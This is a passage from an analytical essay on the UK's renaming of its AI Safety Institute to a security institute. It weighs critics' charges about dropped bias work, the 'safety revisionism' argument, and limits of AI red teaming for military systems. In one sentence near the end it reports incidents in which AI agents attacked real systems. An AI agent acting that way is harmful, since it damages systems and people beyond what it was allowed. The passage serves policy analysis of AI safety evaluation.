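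The renaming did not reduce the institute's program to attack testing. Loss of control has three headings, and some of the societal impacts from 2023 remain under new names. Bias and discrimination are missing, as Kyle had said they would be. The seven areas are only examples, and someone studying human influence might still come across unequal treatment, but none of the areas is specifically about it. On this evidence, Birtwistle was right about bias, but the broader charge that the institute had abandoned everything except security is wrong.

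AI Now, an American research institute often counted among the critics, focused on military uses of AI in its statement (Khlaaf, 2025) and did not mention bias. It welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. It saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses. The government had described the partnership more modestly, as a way to assess the risks of advanced AI.

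### The charge of safety revisionism

Khlaaf's warning came from a larger argument about military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the terms of safety engineering but replacing its demanding methods. They argue that "safety" had already lost its engineering meaning before any government replaced the word with "security".

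Engineers first ask how much risk society will accept from a particular system in a particular setting, then have to demonstrate that the system stays within that limit. Industrial standards express some limits as one of four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail up to once in ten times it is needed, and at the highest no more than once in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with a developer's claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which includes no number and no agreed definition of "catastrophe".

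They make a similar complaint about red teaming, which in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. They consider the AI version closer to what engineers call stress testing. AI red teaming can't establish that a military system is safe, because it usually ignores where and how the system will operate. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

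As a result, military officers may approve a system because its paperwork uses familiar words. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a US Defense Department taskforce on generative AI that evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from established defence standards. They say the British institute took a similar approach. They also argue that elected bodies should decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that companies have been taking over that decision.

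Khlaaf and Myers West say that tests of how people might misuse a model don't measure safety in the engineering sense. They are right, and their argument is strong for a model that helps select targets, where a general test of capability or refusal reveals little about errors in the field. It is weaker as an objection to misuse testing. A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is of little use against an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately, and a government still needs some way to find out whether a model would help a terrorist.

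### What moved the words

Kyle attributed the British change to research findings, telling the committee that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. The institute's measurements, described earlier, support that claim. Such findings can explain why a government spends more on testing cyber and biological capabilities, but not why it drops work on bias. No research had shown by early 2025 that models treated people equally, and a 2024 study had found that they discriminated by dialect.

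National security interests explain more of the pattern. The American taskforce was set up before the election winner returned to office, and Kyle chose a security conference for his announcement. Governments also had a practical reason to specialise. In 2023 the UK government argued that only governments could test for some threats, because the work requires secret knowledge. A university can study bias in chatbots, but it can't easily check a model's answers against classified information about weapons.

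The reference to freedom of speech suggests that politics also mattered. In 2025 the government ruled out work on freedom of speech that it had never announced in the first place, as the founding paper had not listed it among the things the institute would evaluate. Three days before the renaming, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Lutnick made his complaint about censorship less than four months later. The British government may have wanted to protect the institute from the same accusation, though it has not said so in any published document. Kyle's explanation was that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

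The European code complicates an explanation based on national elections. Its drafters removed discrimination from the list of compulsory risks during roughly the same months, although no new American president or British minister was in charge of the drafting. But they worked in the same international climate and heard from many of the same companies, so the comparison can't separate the possible causes. Britain's return to "safety" in 2026 can't separate them either, because it followed both a change of prime minister and a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked real systems.

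The international network of these institutes has also changed its name, and the new one contains neither of the disputed words, "safety" and "security". It was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Documents can show what a government promised to test and what it later removed from the list, but a press release is poor evidence of motive because the government chooses which reasons to give the public. Internal drafts, the number of staff on each subject and a record of tests that were proposed and rejected would be better evidence. The British institute publishes its total annual budget of £66 million beside its seven research areas, but does not say there how much each area receives.
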